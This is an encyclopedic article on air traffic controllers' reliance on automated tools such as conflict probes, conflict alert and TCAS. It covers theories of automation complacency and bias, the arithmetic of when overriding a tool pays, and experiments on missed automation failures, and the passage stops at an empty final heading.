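# Reliance on automation in air traffic control and the difficulty of overriding it

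## How controllers and automated systems share the work

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic moving. Licensed controllers issue instructions to aircraft and are responsible for keeping them apart. They have worked with computers since the 1960s. Software now tracks each flight, labels it on the screen, predicts its path and sounds a warning when two aircraft come too close. Newer software, much of it still experimental, recommends how to respond to the warning. Controllers have kept formal responsibility throughout, but this does not ensure that they can still notice when the software is wrong and override it in time.

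### Controllers and the separation minimum

Three kinds of controller normally handle an airliner's flight. A tower controller works largely by looking out of the window, and decides who may taxi, enter a runway, take off or land. An approach controller handles the airspace for some tens of miles around an airport, directing departures out of it and merging arrivals from several directions into one line for the runway. Between airports, en route controllers follow the flight by screen and radio from a centre that may be hundreds of miles away. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, each worked by one controller or, more often, a pair. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe the en route job as separating aircraft through climb, cruise and descent, sequencing them, and coordinating their handover to the next sector.

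The separation minimum is the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. It has a horizontal and a vertical part, and aircraft must always meet at least one of them. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for en route trainees in Britain as 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) or 1,000 feet (about 300 m). One aircraft may therefore pass directly over another if they are 1,000 feet apart. Near airports the horizontal figure is often 3 miles. A conflict is a predicted or actual loss of this minimum. It is not yet a collision, but there may be little time to prevent one. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would close a gap of 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds.

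Trainees also learn to arrange traffic so that aircraft would stay separated even if the controller gave no further instructions. When one aircraft has to climb through the level of another, the controller first clears it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and clears it to climb further only after their paths have diverged. Carvell and colleagues call this a fail-safe way of working. Separation then does not depend on anyone noticing an alert.

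### One flight and the software it meets

The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management, describes three layers of protection against collision: planning that prevents crowding, separation by the controller, and last-moment collision avoidance. Every layer uses software, and the time available to think shrinks from hours in the first layer to seconds in the last.

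Long before an airliner leaves on a two-hour trip between busy airports, flow planning software compares the number of flights due in each sector with the number the sector can accept. In a keynote on EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, Santurbano explained that machine learning helps flow managers there estimate traffic hours ahead, including the likelihood of military restrictions. If demand is too high, the flight gets a slot, which is a time at which it may depart. A slot is closer to a command than to advice. It binds the airline and the tower, though flow managers can change it. The en route controller mostly just receives the reduced traffic that results.

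Once the aircraft is in the air, every controller who handles it uses two programs. Flight data processing sends the flight plan and its updates to the sectors along the route. Radar data processing turns replies from the aircraft's transponder, a radio device that answers radar with identity and altitude, into a moving symbol with a data block showing call sign, altitude, speed and often whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council study of human factors in air traffic control, describes how controllers used to identify a blip by telling an aircraft to turn and watching for the blip that turned. Both programs provide information about the present, so the controller has no advice to disregard and can ask the pilot if the screen seems wrong.

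A conflict probe is a planning tool that projects flight plans and trajectories forward, commonly up to about 20 minutes, and marks pairs of aircraft that would come too close. The controller is free to disregard it, and at that range should often wait, since winds and climb rates may remove the conflict. The prediction also depends on the computer having the current flight plan. The National Research Council pointed out that an instruction written on a paper flight strip (the slip on which controllers record each flight) did not enter the database until somebody also typed it in. A probe using the old plan can mark a conflict the controller has already solved, or miss one the new instruction has created.

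Conflict alert, called short-term conflict alert in Europe, looks a much shorter time ahead, usually no more than about two minutes. It extrapolates radar tracks and flashes or sounds when two aircraft are about to lose separation. It only warns the controller, who works out the remedy and may decide that none is needed. Designers have to trade early warning against two kinds of unwanted alarm. False alerts occur when there is no real conflict, while nuisance alerts are technically correct but useless because the controller already has the situation under control. The National Research Council's example of an irritating "false alarm" was in fact a nuisance alert, because the controller knew about the conflict and was about to resolve it.

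Arrival planning tools propose a landing order and a time for each aircraft, often before it begins its descent. Some also show each aircraft on one approach path as a dimmed "ghost" at the matching position on the other path, so the controller can see the gaps before the streams merge. The proposed sequence is a recommendation that the controller may change, though moving one aircraft disturbs the plan for those behind it. At lower altitudes, a minimum safe altitude warning system alerts the controller if an aircraft's projected path, typically some tens of seconds ahead, would meet terrain or an obstacle. The controller judges the warning and alerts the crew. The aircraft also carries a separate ground proximity warning system for the pilots.

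### How TCAS picks opposite commands

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is carried on board the aircraft and works independently of ground radar, flight plans and controllers. It can issue direct commands to the pilot.

The unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and obtains their range and altitude. It then measures danger in time instead of distance, an idea that John Morrel of Bendix Aviation proposed in 1956. In its simplest form:

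time to closest approach ≈ range ÷ closing speed

Two jets 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots would reach their closest approach in 30 seconds. At 120 knots they would take four minutes, and no alert would be due yet. EUROCONTROL puts the first alert, a traffic advisory, at typically 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach. It prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a resolution advisory, which follows at 15 to 35 seconds. The resolution advisory is always a vertical command, to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed.

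If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that their commands don't cancel out. Each unit estimates whether a climb or a descent would create the larger vertical gap, and sends its choice to the other over Mode S, a data link between transponders. A unit that has received "climb" from the other aircraft selects "descend" for its own. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The units keep recalculating throughout the encounter, and can strengthen, weaken or reverse a command as the aircraft move. According to a booklet on TCAS from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, version 7.1 improved reversals for cases where one aircraft chases the other vertically. It also replaced an ambiguous "adjust vertical speed" command with "level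 off".

TCAS has a narrower purpose than the controller. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, gives the vertical spacing TCAS is designed to achieve as 300 to 700 feet. A resolution advisory can therefore work as intended and still leave two aircraft closer than the separation minimum.

Either crew can also disrupt the scheme. Each command is based on the assumption that the other crew will comply, and EUROCONTROL warns that if one crew ignores its command, the other aircraft may have less protection than if the first had carried no TCAS. TCAS has no access to the autopilot settings, so an aircraft climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, as the controller intended, can trigger an advisory in both.

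The controller usually learns of a TCAS advisory only when a pilot reports it, although some countries also send it to the controller's screen. Pilots must follow the advisory even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The National Research Council concluded in 1997 that TCAS in effect moved authority from the controller to a machine and the pilot, and that controllers who felt they had lost authority were right.

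### Reliance without recommendations

The ground tools that help keep aircraft separated leave the solution to the controller. Controllers can still depend heavily on these tools, because de facto reliance, meaning dependence on a system in practice whatever the rules say about who decides, begins well before a machine recommends anything.

En route controllers never see the aircraft themselves. The symbols on their screens come from a tracking program that smooths out small irregularities in the radar data, and its designers had to choose how much to smooth without erasing real deviations. Software may also move overlapping labels, called data blocks, apart to keep them legible. This can mislead controllers, and the National Research Council noted that those who are used to judging the relative position of aircraft from their labels can no longer do so. Software therefore shapes controllers'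 picture of the traffic even when it gives them no advice.

Computers also now store much of what controllers used to keep track of themselves. Controllers once wrote every flight's details on paper strips and tilted a strip sideways as a reminder that something remained to be done. Handing a flight to another sector required a conversation, but since the 1970s a computer has been able to do it without one. The National Research Council defined automation as a device or system that does all or part of what a human operator used to do. It added that once a machine has fully taken over a function, people stop thinking of that function as automation. That seems true of radar tracking, and it is one reason a controller may sincerely deny relying on automation while using a great deal of it.

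Paper strips and voice reports remain a fallback where there is no radar, but they cannot handle as much traffic, and this is where reliance on automation is hardest to undo. Managers set each sector's traffic limit on the assumption that radar, flight data and the other tools are working. Hiring more controllers and dividing the airspace into smaller sectors does not remove the dependence, because smaller sectors require more handovers and coordination. The National Research Council observed that by 1997 many of the busiest regions had already taken this approach about as far as they could. Automation was expected to handle further growth in traffic. If the tools fail during a busy hour, the controller still has the traffic they made possible, and managers have to reduce it before older methods can cope. Passengers experience the general dependence on these systems as disrupted flights,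 as in Euronews' *UK flights disrupted after second air traffic control glitch in month* (2026).

### Three things called override

Overriding an automated system means rejecting or overruling what it recommends or does and acting on one's own judgement. In air traffic control, the term covers at least three acts, which place different demands on a person.

A controller can ignore an alert without taking any action. They look at the two aircraft, decide that the alert is false or a nuisance, and carry on. The judgement is difficult because the one alert about a real conflict looks much like the many unwanted ones at first glance.

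Rejecting a recommendation is harder than accepting it, because the controller must still solve the traffic problem. That takes a reason to distrust the proposed solution, a better solution, and enough time to carry it out. The outcome also depends on what the software does when the controller doesn't respond. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which the National Research Council adopted, includes a step at which the machine acts only after a person approves. At the next step up, the machine acts unless a person vetoes in time, so a distracted controller who does nothing lets the advice through instead of blocking it.

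To take back a task, a controller must stop the machine and finish the work by hand. The controller therefore has to know how far the machine has got, and the design must permit the intervention, which some designs do not. The National Research Council gave the example of the Airbus A320, whose pilots could override its protection against extreme manoeuvres only by switching off flight control computers, whereas the Boeing 777 had softer limits that its crew could exceed. In air traffic control, a controller cannot recall a clearance that software has already sent to an aircraft and has to issue another, perhaps after the pilot has begun to turn.

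The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering data to recommending an action to carrying it out. It largely determines which of these acts a controller will face. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) split Sheridan's single scale into separate ratings for gathering information, choosing an action and executing it. It argued that the machine should have a smaller share in choosing when the outcome is less certain. Handing a flight to the next sector is more predictable than giving an instruction to an aircraft, because the pilot may misunderstand the instruction or be unable to comply.

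### Who makes the separation decision in 2026

In early 2026 Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work for NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, reported that no operational system automated the controller's decisions. Tools flagged possible conflicts and predicted flight paths but did not suggest what to do. This fits the other evidence on keeping aircraft separated, but it slightly overstates the case for arrivals, where software does suggest a landing order. The group's AI agents were controlling simulated traffic in tests while instructors watched.

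Newer operational systems have not changed this division of work. The FAA's SMART serves traffic managers and does not separate aircraft. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as an aid for anticipating congestion and weather disruption. In November, it was being extended to the airspace of all 22 American en route centres (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*).

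Carvell and colleagues name ARGOS, a prototype at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, as the closest anyone has come. It uses hand-built rules of thumb more than recent AI techniques. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the finished system would show the controller the conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them, and under certain conditions, such as night traffic, carry them out itself. It was still under development in mid-2026, when EUROCONTROL invited bids for a programmer to work on its controller interface (*Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services*, 2026).

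In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx, who heads the centre's air traffic management development, sets two goals. Automation should help controllers make and carry out decisions in complex traffic, and it should handle separation entirely in basic traffic, sending instructions to aircraft by data link. The software must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart now. Because predictions are less certain further ahead, the minimum rises to 6 miles for positions predicted one minute ahead and 8 miles for those eight minutes ahead. According to Hendrickx, automating a little more of everything each year would lead to a stage where software makes most of the decisions and operators monitor it. The centre hopes to skip that stage by fully automating basic traffic first.

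## Theories of why people fail to override automation

Psychologists have worried for more than forty years about the monitoring stage that Maastricht hopes to skip. They have several explanations for why people fail to step in, including fading skill and divided attention. But even a fully alert expert would struggle, because the machine's errors are rare and hard to tell from the expert's own, and there may be only seconds to act.

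### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the problem with examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation also takes away what operators need to take over successfully.

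Operators who monitor automation instead of working by hand lose their manual skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After watching a machine do it for long enough, the experienced operator works like a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skill of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have.

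A skilled operator also needs to know what is currently going on. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and provisional decisions, which takes longer than reading a dial. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine has none of these and must act on very little information.

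Bainbridge concluded from vigilance research published in 1950 that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than a person, since the person has no good standard by which to judge those decisions.

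The theory predicts that operators will have the most trouble taking over from the most reliable machines, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. The theory also predicts trouble with machines that compensate for a developing fault, because compensating hides the fault until the machine can no longer do it. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

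Unlike the operators in this account, controllers still choose the instructions that separate aircraft, so they practise that skill on every shift. Skill decay therefore does little to explain why a controller might fail to overrule a conflict probe today. It better explains why controllers might struggle with fallback methods they rarely use. It could also become a problem under Maastricht's plan to hand basic traffic to software, because controllers would keep the complex traffic but lose the easy traffic they now practise on. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

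### Where attention goes

In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey emphasized the role of attention in automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. A person who has several tasks, and a tool that usually gets one of them right, will spend more attention on the others. Complacency therefore results from how people divide their attention, and it can occur even when they aren't lazy or bored.

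If boredom were the cause, checking should be worst when the operator has nothing else to do, whereas on the attention account it should be worst when the operator is busy with other work. The attention account also implies that checking should improve if the tool is visibly unreliable, but not through practice alone, because practice with a reliable tool mostly shows people that checking finds nothing. Parasuraman and Manzey reported complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that extended practice does not eliminate it. They also warned that two people who share a monitoring task may each do less of it, which is relevant to en route sectors worked by a pair of controllers.

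Parasuraman and Manzey gave a similar explanation for automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to fail to act when there is none, instead of weighing other available information. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) distinguished three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some do not check all the evidence that could have contradicted it, some see the contradiction but follow the advice anyway, and some look at the contradictory information but do not take it in.

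A remedy for one of these may not help with another. A prompt to open the flight's details could help a controller who has not looked at them, but not one who has looked without taking them in. The controller who saw the contradiction and sided with the tool may have made the sensible choice, and the arithmetic below shows why.

It is also hard to say how much checking would be enough. Suppose a tool makes one error in 1,000 judgements and each check takes five seconds. The controller would spend about 83 minutes checking for every error found, time that could have gone to other aircraft. Infrequent checking is a mistake only if the controller could have divided their attention better. That is easy to assert after an accident, because by then everybody knows which judgement was wrong.

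### Losing the picture

Situation awareness, which controllers usually call "the picture", means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. It is related to attention but distinct from it. A controller may be looking at the right two aircraft and still not expect one to climb, if software planned the climb and the controller never had to think about it.

People tend to remember what they have worked out for themselves better than what they have been told. Controllers' mental picture of the traffic should therefore weaken most when software starts choosing actions, and less when it only collects and displays information. This would help explain why controllers can rely so heavily on radar tracking and still know their traffic well.

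A controller's mental picture of the traffic can fade within minutes, whereas skill fades over months or years. Simulator training can restore skill but not the picture of current traffic, so even a well-trained controller may be unable to take over quickly.

### The degree-of-automation trade-off

Combining these ideas, researchers predict that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload. They also predict that when the automation fails, performance is worse than it would have been with less automation, because the operator knows less about the situation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

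The main support is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and calculated rank correlations with performance, which run from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (an average correlation of +0.51) but worse performance after people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34). The correlation with performance after resuming manual work was −0.90 in the six experiments that compared tools for analysing a situation with tools that also recommended or took action. If reliable, that figure would make it unusually risky to move from tools that warn controllers to tools that advise them. But it is much weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured the return to manual work, and both came from the same Berlin group.

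In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the findings are weak evidence about complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and the one experiment with en route controllers showed no relation between the degree of automation and any of the six outcomes. They also doubted that complex systems fit on a single scale. Several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their procedures and then abandoned them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit a simple ranking.

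A later study by Jamieson and Skraaning, with professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator, found that awareness improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study could not test the theory, because a valve in the plant failed while the automated aid kept working. They added that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' ratings suggested more trouble staying in the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their doubts in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

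The reply seems right about the valve, since the theory concerns failures of the aid itself. But it provides no evidence from professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the theory applies to real work is still an open question. For controllers, the trade-off is a plausible hypothesis with little direct support.

Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a contrary result. It compared an aid that waited for people to carry out its recommendations with one that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. People with the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better when it broke down. Differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret, but people may scrutinize a machine more when it is about to act than when it is only giving advice. According to lecture slides from NASA, designers can also soften the trade-off by making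 it easier to see what the automation is doing.

### When the controller and the tool disagree

Whether controllers should override automation more often, as these theories can seem to imply, depends on how good they are compared with the tool and on what they know when their judgment differs from its output.

Take a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether two aircraft will lose separation. The tool is right 99% of the time and the controller 90%, and their errors are independent. There are two ways to disagree:

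- The tool is right and the controller wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099
- The tool is wrong and the controller right: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

In 1,000 judgements, the controller and the tool would disagree 108 times. The tool would be right in 99 of those cases, or about 92%, and the controller in the other 9. A controller who overrode the tool at every disagreement would therefore correct 9 errors but introduce 99.

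The controller therefore needs some sign that the tool has failed in this case. When the two disagree, the initial odds are 11 to 1 that the tool is right, so a sign justifies an override only if it is more than 11 times as common in disagreements where the tool is wrong as in those where the controller is wrong. Feeling sure is not enough unless the controller seldom feels sure when mistaken. Knowing that the conflict probe is using an old flight plan would be a better sign.

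If such a sign is present in 8 of the 9 disagreements where the tool is wrong, the result depends on how often it also appears in the 99 where the tool is right.

| What the controller does | Right answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Overrides at every disagreement | 900 |
| Never overrides | 990 |
| Overrides on a sign that misleads in 20 of the 99 | 978 |
| Overrides on a sign that misleads in 4 of the 99 | 994 |
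| Overrides only when the tool is wrong | 999 |

Controllers and their tools often use the same radar tracks and flight plans, so bad data can mislead both, and their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the tool is wrong in 10 and the controller in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 1 case. If both are wrong in 5 cases instead, the controller can catch only the tool's other 5 errors, because half of its failures produce no disagreement. The two still disagree in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 95 of them.

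The calculation also counts every error as equally bad, which a controller shouldn't do. If the tool finds no conflict and the controller suspects one, a small change of heading may be worthwhile even if the tool is probably right. At odds of 11 to 1 in the tool's favor, the change is justified if missing a conflict would be more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary turn, which it surely would be. However, those odds apply in this direction only if conflicts are about as common as non-conflicts among the aircraft pairs in question.

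People can also err by trusting a tool too little. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a study of yes-or-no judgements made with an automated aid, starts from the observation that users tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help. A high rate of overriding therefore doesn't prove that people are supervising the automation well.

### Why alerts lose credibility

Conflicts between aircraft are much rarer than non-conflicts, so most alerts can be false even when the software is accurate. Suppose that 1 pair of aircraft in 1,000 is in conflict, and that the software detects 99% of conflicts and gives a false alert for 1% of safe pairs. Out of 100,000 pairs, 100 are in conflict, and the software detects 99 of them. It also gives false alerts for 999 of the 99,900 safe pairs. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are correct.

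The software misses a conflict in about one of every 98,900 aircraft pairs for which it gives no alert. If a controller got 20 alerts a shift, about 18 would be false, and the software would miss a conflict about once in 55 shifts. Nuisance alerts would add to the false ones. Almost all of this experience would encourage the controller to dismiss alerts and to relax when there are none.

Dismissing the alerts would still be a mistake. An alert means the chance of a conflict is 9% rather than 0.1%, which is easily enough to justify checking the two aircraft. But checking takes time and usually finds no conflict, so a busy controller has a reason to spend less and less time on it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls the result the cry-wolf effect and gives air traffic conflict detection as an example. According to earlier research it cites, a person with an alarm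 may do better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low.

Designers cannot easily fix this problem. For half of the alerts in the example to be correct, the false alert rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% with no drop in the detection rate. Designers usually reduce false alerts by having the software wait for stronger evidence, which leads to later warnings or more missed conflicts. The problem gets worse as controllers prevent more conflicts. If only 1 pair of aircraft in 10,000 were in danger, about 1% of the same software's alerts would be correct.

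### The seconds available

Two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles a minute. If conflict alert sounds one minute before they lose a 5-mile separation minimum, they are 21 miles apart. Before that minute is over, the following has to happen:

- The controller notices the alert and finds the two aircraft.
- The controller decides whether the alert is real.
- If software has recommended a solution, the controller reads it, judges it and perhaps rejects it.
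- The controller chooses an instruction and checks that it won't create a conflict with a third aircraft.
- The controller waits for a gap on the radio and transmits.
- The pilot understands the instruction, reads it back and acts on it.
- The aircraft moves far enough to restore separation.

The last step alone may take most of the minute. If both aircraft are at the same level and one climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, it needs 40 seconds to gain 1,000 feet, which leaves 20 seconds for the other steps. A two-minute warning would leave 80 seconds.

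TCAS can shorten the time further. It can issue a resolution advisory 35 seconds before closest approach, which is 16 seconds before these aircraft lose separation. Pilots follow TCAS from then on, so a controller who gets a one-minute warning may have only about 44 seconds to correct the ground software.

Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds need an automatic response, and that failures in aircraft develop more slowly. For failures of intermediate speed, she advised gaining time with a response that the operator has practised until it needs little thought. An air traffic controller might instruct an aircraft to stop its climb, which may not solve the conflict but can give the controller time to work out what will.

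Controllers have the least time when two aircraft are flying head-on. An aircraft overtaking another by 60 knots gains only one mile a minute. With 20 minutes' warning from a conflict probe, even a head-on pair would be 320 miles apart, and the controller would have plenty of time to examine a recommendation. But the prediction is less certain that far ahead, so it is harder to tell whether the tool is wrong, and by the time the evidence is clear, little time is left to act on it.

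### When control is meaningful

Drawing on this kind of research, the philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors (2019) argue that people defer to any system that works most of the time, and that neither expertise nor training reliably prevents this. They call human control of a system meaningful only if the system does what its operators want and the operators can correct or stop it in time to prevent the worst outcomes, so a formal right to override is not enough. If they are right, somebody whose only job is to monitor such a system does not meaningfully control it.

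On this view, fairly good tools are the most dangerous. Users stay alert when a tool is plainly poor, and a nearly perfect tool makes so few errors that complacency does little harm. Zerilli and co-authors therefore advise that, except in special cases, people should not use a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human expert. They also suggest letting the machine take over whole parts of a decision that it handles to that standard, while a person does real work on the rest without interfering in the machine's part.

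New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned a system that could accept simple claims but never decline one, and that passed anything doubtful to staff. Maastricht's plan for basic traffic divides the work in a similar way. However, a doubtful claim can wait, whereas two aircraft that stop being basic traffic keep getting closer while a controller builds up a picture of them. The controller also has no safe default like paying the claim.

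The most serious objection is that a tool can be better than the person on average and still benefit from the person's help. In the disagreement example, the tool was right 990 times and the controller 900, yet a controller who knew when the tool had failed could have prevented 9 of its 10 errors. The controller's help matters most if the tool's failures cluster in odd situations that people recognise easily, such as when a pilot sounds confused on the radio. Keeping the controller out of the tool's part of the work would then remove a protection against those failures.

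Defenders of the argument can answer that a controller would have to keep watching for such situations, which people do badly. It would be better to build the warning signs into the software, so that it hands over the traffic or sounds an alarm. That works for the signs designers have thought of, but for others, Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm has failed is still unanswered.

It is also difficult to know when a tool is good enough to leave unsupervised. If it makes no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10 million decisions would therefore take about 30 million decisions without a failure, in conditions like those it will meet in service. Until then, somebody has to supervise a tool that seems to work nearly all the time, which Zerilli and co-authors consider the most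 dangerous arrangement.

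## Experiments on missed automation failures

Experimenters test whether people notice automation failures by giving them a control task with a software aid, making the aid fail without warning, and recording whether and how quickly they react. The most useful comparison is with people who handle the same traffic without the aid. Most participants have been students, who are much easier to recruit than licensed controllers.

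### Two missed pairs in two hours

In the 1980s the FAA planned to automate en route control in stages, and expected controllers to end up monitoring a largely computer-run system. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested whether people monitoring such a system would catch the computer's mistakes. Their 40 participants were university students with no air traffic control training.

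Each student watched a simulated radar screen for two hours while 16 aircraft moved along two flight paths. The harder part of the task was noticing when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which happened 24 times and required constantly comparing the data blocks. Half of the students had an aid that displayed a message when it detected such a pair, but it missed two of the 24, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching those pairs was an important part of the job.

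The students with the aid noticed 35 of the 40 pairs that it missed (two for each of 20 students), and those without it noticed 36 of the same 40. Everyone in both groups noticed the first pair. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aid to make the students less watchful, especially towards the end.

At the first failure, students with the aid took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the pair, compared with 14.1 seconds for those without it. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would close nearly 4 miles in the extra 14 seconds. By the second failure the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students became about 10 seconds slower. The students with the aid were only about 2 seconds faster than before, so there is little sign that the first failure taught them to check more.

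Thackray and Touchstone concluded that complacency might not be a significant problem over relatively short periods, but warned against generalizing to very reliable systems. With only 40 observations in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rates runs from 16 percentage points worse with the aid to 11 points better, so the experiment could not rule out that the aid substantially reduced detection.

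The aid was useful when it worked. Students took 6.6 seconds to locate a pair after a message, whereas those without the aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to notice one in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Removing the aid to prevent complacency would have made students faster on two pairs but slower on 22.

### Experienced controllers with an imperfect aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied a similar question with experienced, fully qualified controllers. They simulated Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and be primarily responsible for staying clear of nearby aircraft. As Metzger and Parasuraman described it, controllers would manage the flow of traffic and intervene only if separation fell below a certain value.

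The controllers had a decision aid for conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved their performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

This result is the most direct evidence that experience does not protect controllers from an aid's failures. The controllers tested had the skill to find the conflict, since they did better without the aid. However, the result comes from a single conflict, whose geometry and timing may have affected it.

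Under Free Flight, controllers also lose much of what helps them notice problems today. A controller who has just cleared an aircraft to climb knows that it will climb and which aircraft are above it. In Free Flight, the pilot may climb without asking, and the controller has to notice this on the screen. The finding therefore applies more directly to a future in which controllers mostly monitor traffic than to current en route work, in which they plan it.

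*Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* reports an experiment that compared several kinds of automation. When the automation was unreliable, participants took significantly longer to detect an upcoming collision if the automation had been doing higher-order work than if it had only been gathering information. Participants who had paid less attention to aircraft altitudes and destinations did worse, and this reduced attention statistically accounted for the delay. The result fits the theory that people become less aware of the situation when automation handles more of the cognitive work.

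A researcher describing what appears to be the same experiment told General Aviation News (2009) that she had expected one failure to make people more cautious, so she gave them another scenario with a second failure. The groups with more automation still had lower situation awareness and detected the problem more slowly. Like the 1989 times, this suggests that experiencing one failure does little to improve checking.

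### A conflict probe on the main screen

*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) describes a later FAA test of a conflict probe with eight certified en route controllers. The researchers wanted to know how reliable the probe had to be before its alerts were worth showing on the main radar screen. The alerts already appeared on a second screen, normally used by the radar controller's assistant.

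Each controller worked alone in a simulated high-altitude sector based on one at Indianapolis. They completed twelve 50-minute runs, in which traffic rose to 125% of the level that normally alerts managers to a possible overload. The experiment was meant to compare five levels of reliability, from about 60% to 86%, defined as the share of cases in which the probe correctly gave an alert or correctly gave none. But because of a setup mistake, the relevant simulator settings were the same in every run. The experiment therefore showed little about how reliability affects monitoring, though it could still compare the two screen arrangements.

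Alerts on the main screen helped controllers correct their own mistakes. In 22 cases, controllers cleared an aircraft to climb or descend, then withdrew some or all of the clearance because of another aircraft. They took an average of 25.6 seconds to do so when the main screen showed an alert and 62.6 seconds when it did not. In another 12 cases, a controller typed in an altitude, got an alert and changed the altitude about six seconds later, before instructing the pilot. Safety depends on the software catching controllers' errors as well as on controllers being free to override it.

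Showing alerts on the main screen may have had drawbacks. Observers rated the controllers' situation awareness slightly lower with this display, and thought the controllers were reacting to the probe instead of looking for conflicts. Controllers also gave fewer pilots timely instructions to switch to the next sector's radio frequency, 79% compared with 83%. That difference was statistically significant, but the evidence may be weaker than it seems because the test treated 2,272 radio transfers as independent when the same eight people had made all of them.

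Individual incidents show how differently controllers can treat the same tool:

- One controller turned an aircraft to avoid restricted airspace and put it in the path of another. The probe gave no alert, and the controller noticed only when the short-term conflict alert went off. "No alert on those two," the controller said, and admitted to having completely forgotten about it.
- Another controller saw two aircraft that were going to pass about 6 miles apart, asked why they weren't red, and planned to move one of them anyway. The probe was right that they would stay legally separated, but the controller wanted a larger margin.
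- A third controller judged that an aircraft was clear of traffic and descended it into another. A red alert was showing on the assistant's screen, where the controller did not see it.

In the first incident, the controller seems to have relied on the probe, but might have forgotten the other aircraft even without one. In the second, the controller was prepared to act even though the software had given no alert. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often controllers respond in either way.

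The participants were also unusual in that they belonged to a national team that examined the FAA's en route software, and they spent a lot of time away from live traffic. Willems and colleagues thought this might have made them quicker to find flaws. On the other hand, they knew the software better than a typical controller.

According to the same report, instructors found it hard to tell whether trainees in the assistant's position could detect conflicts, because the probe showed them the conflicts well in advance. Weak trainees might go unnoticed until they began training for the radar position.

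### How wrong advice affects a judgement

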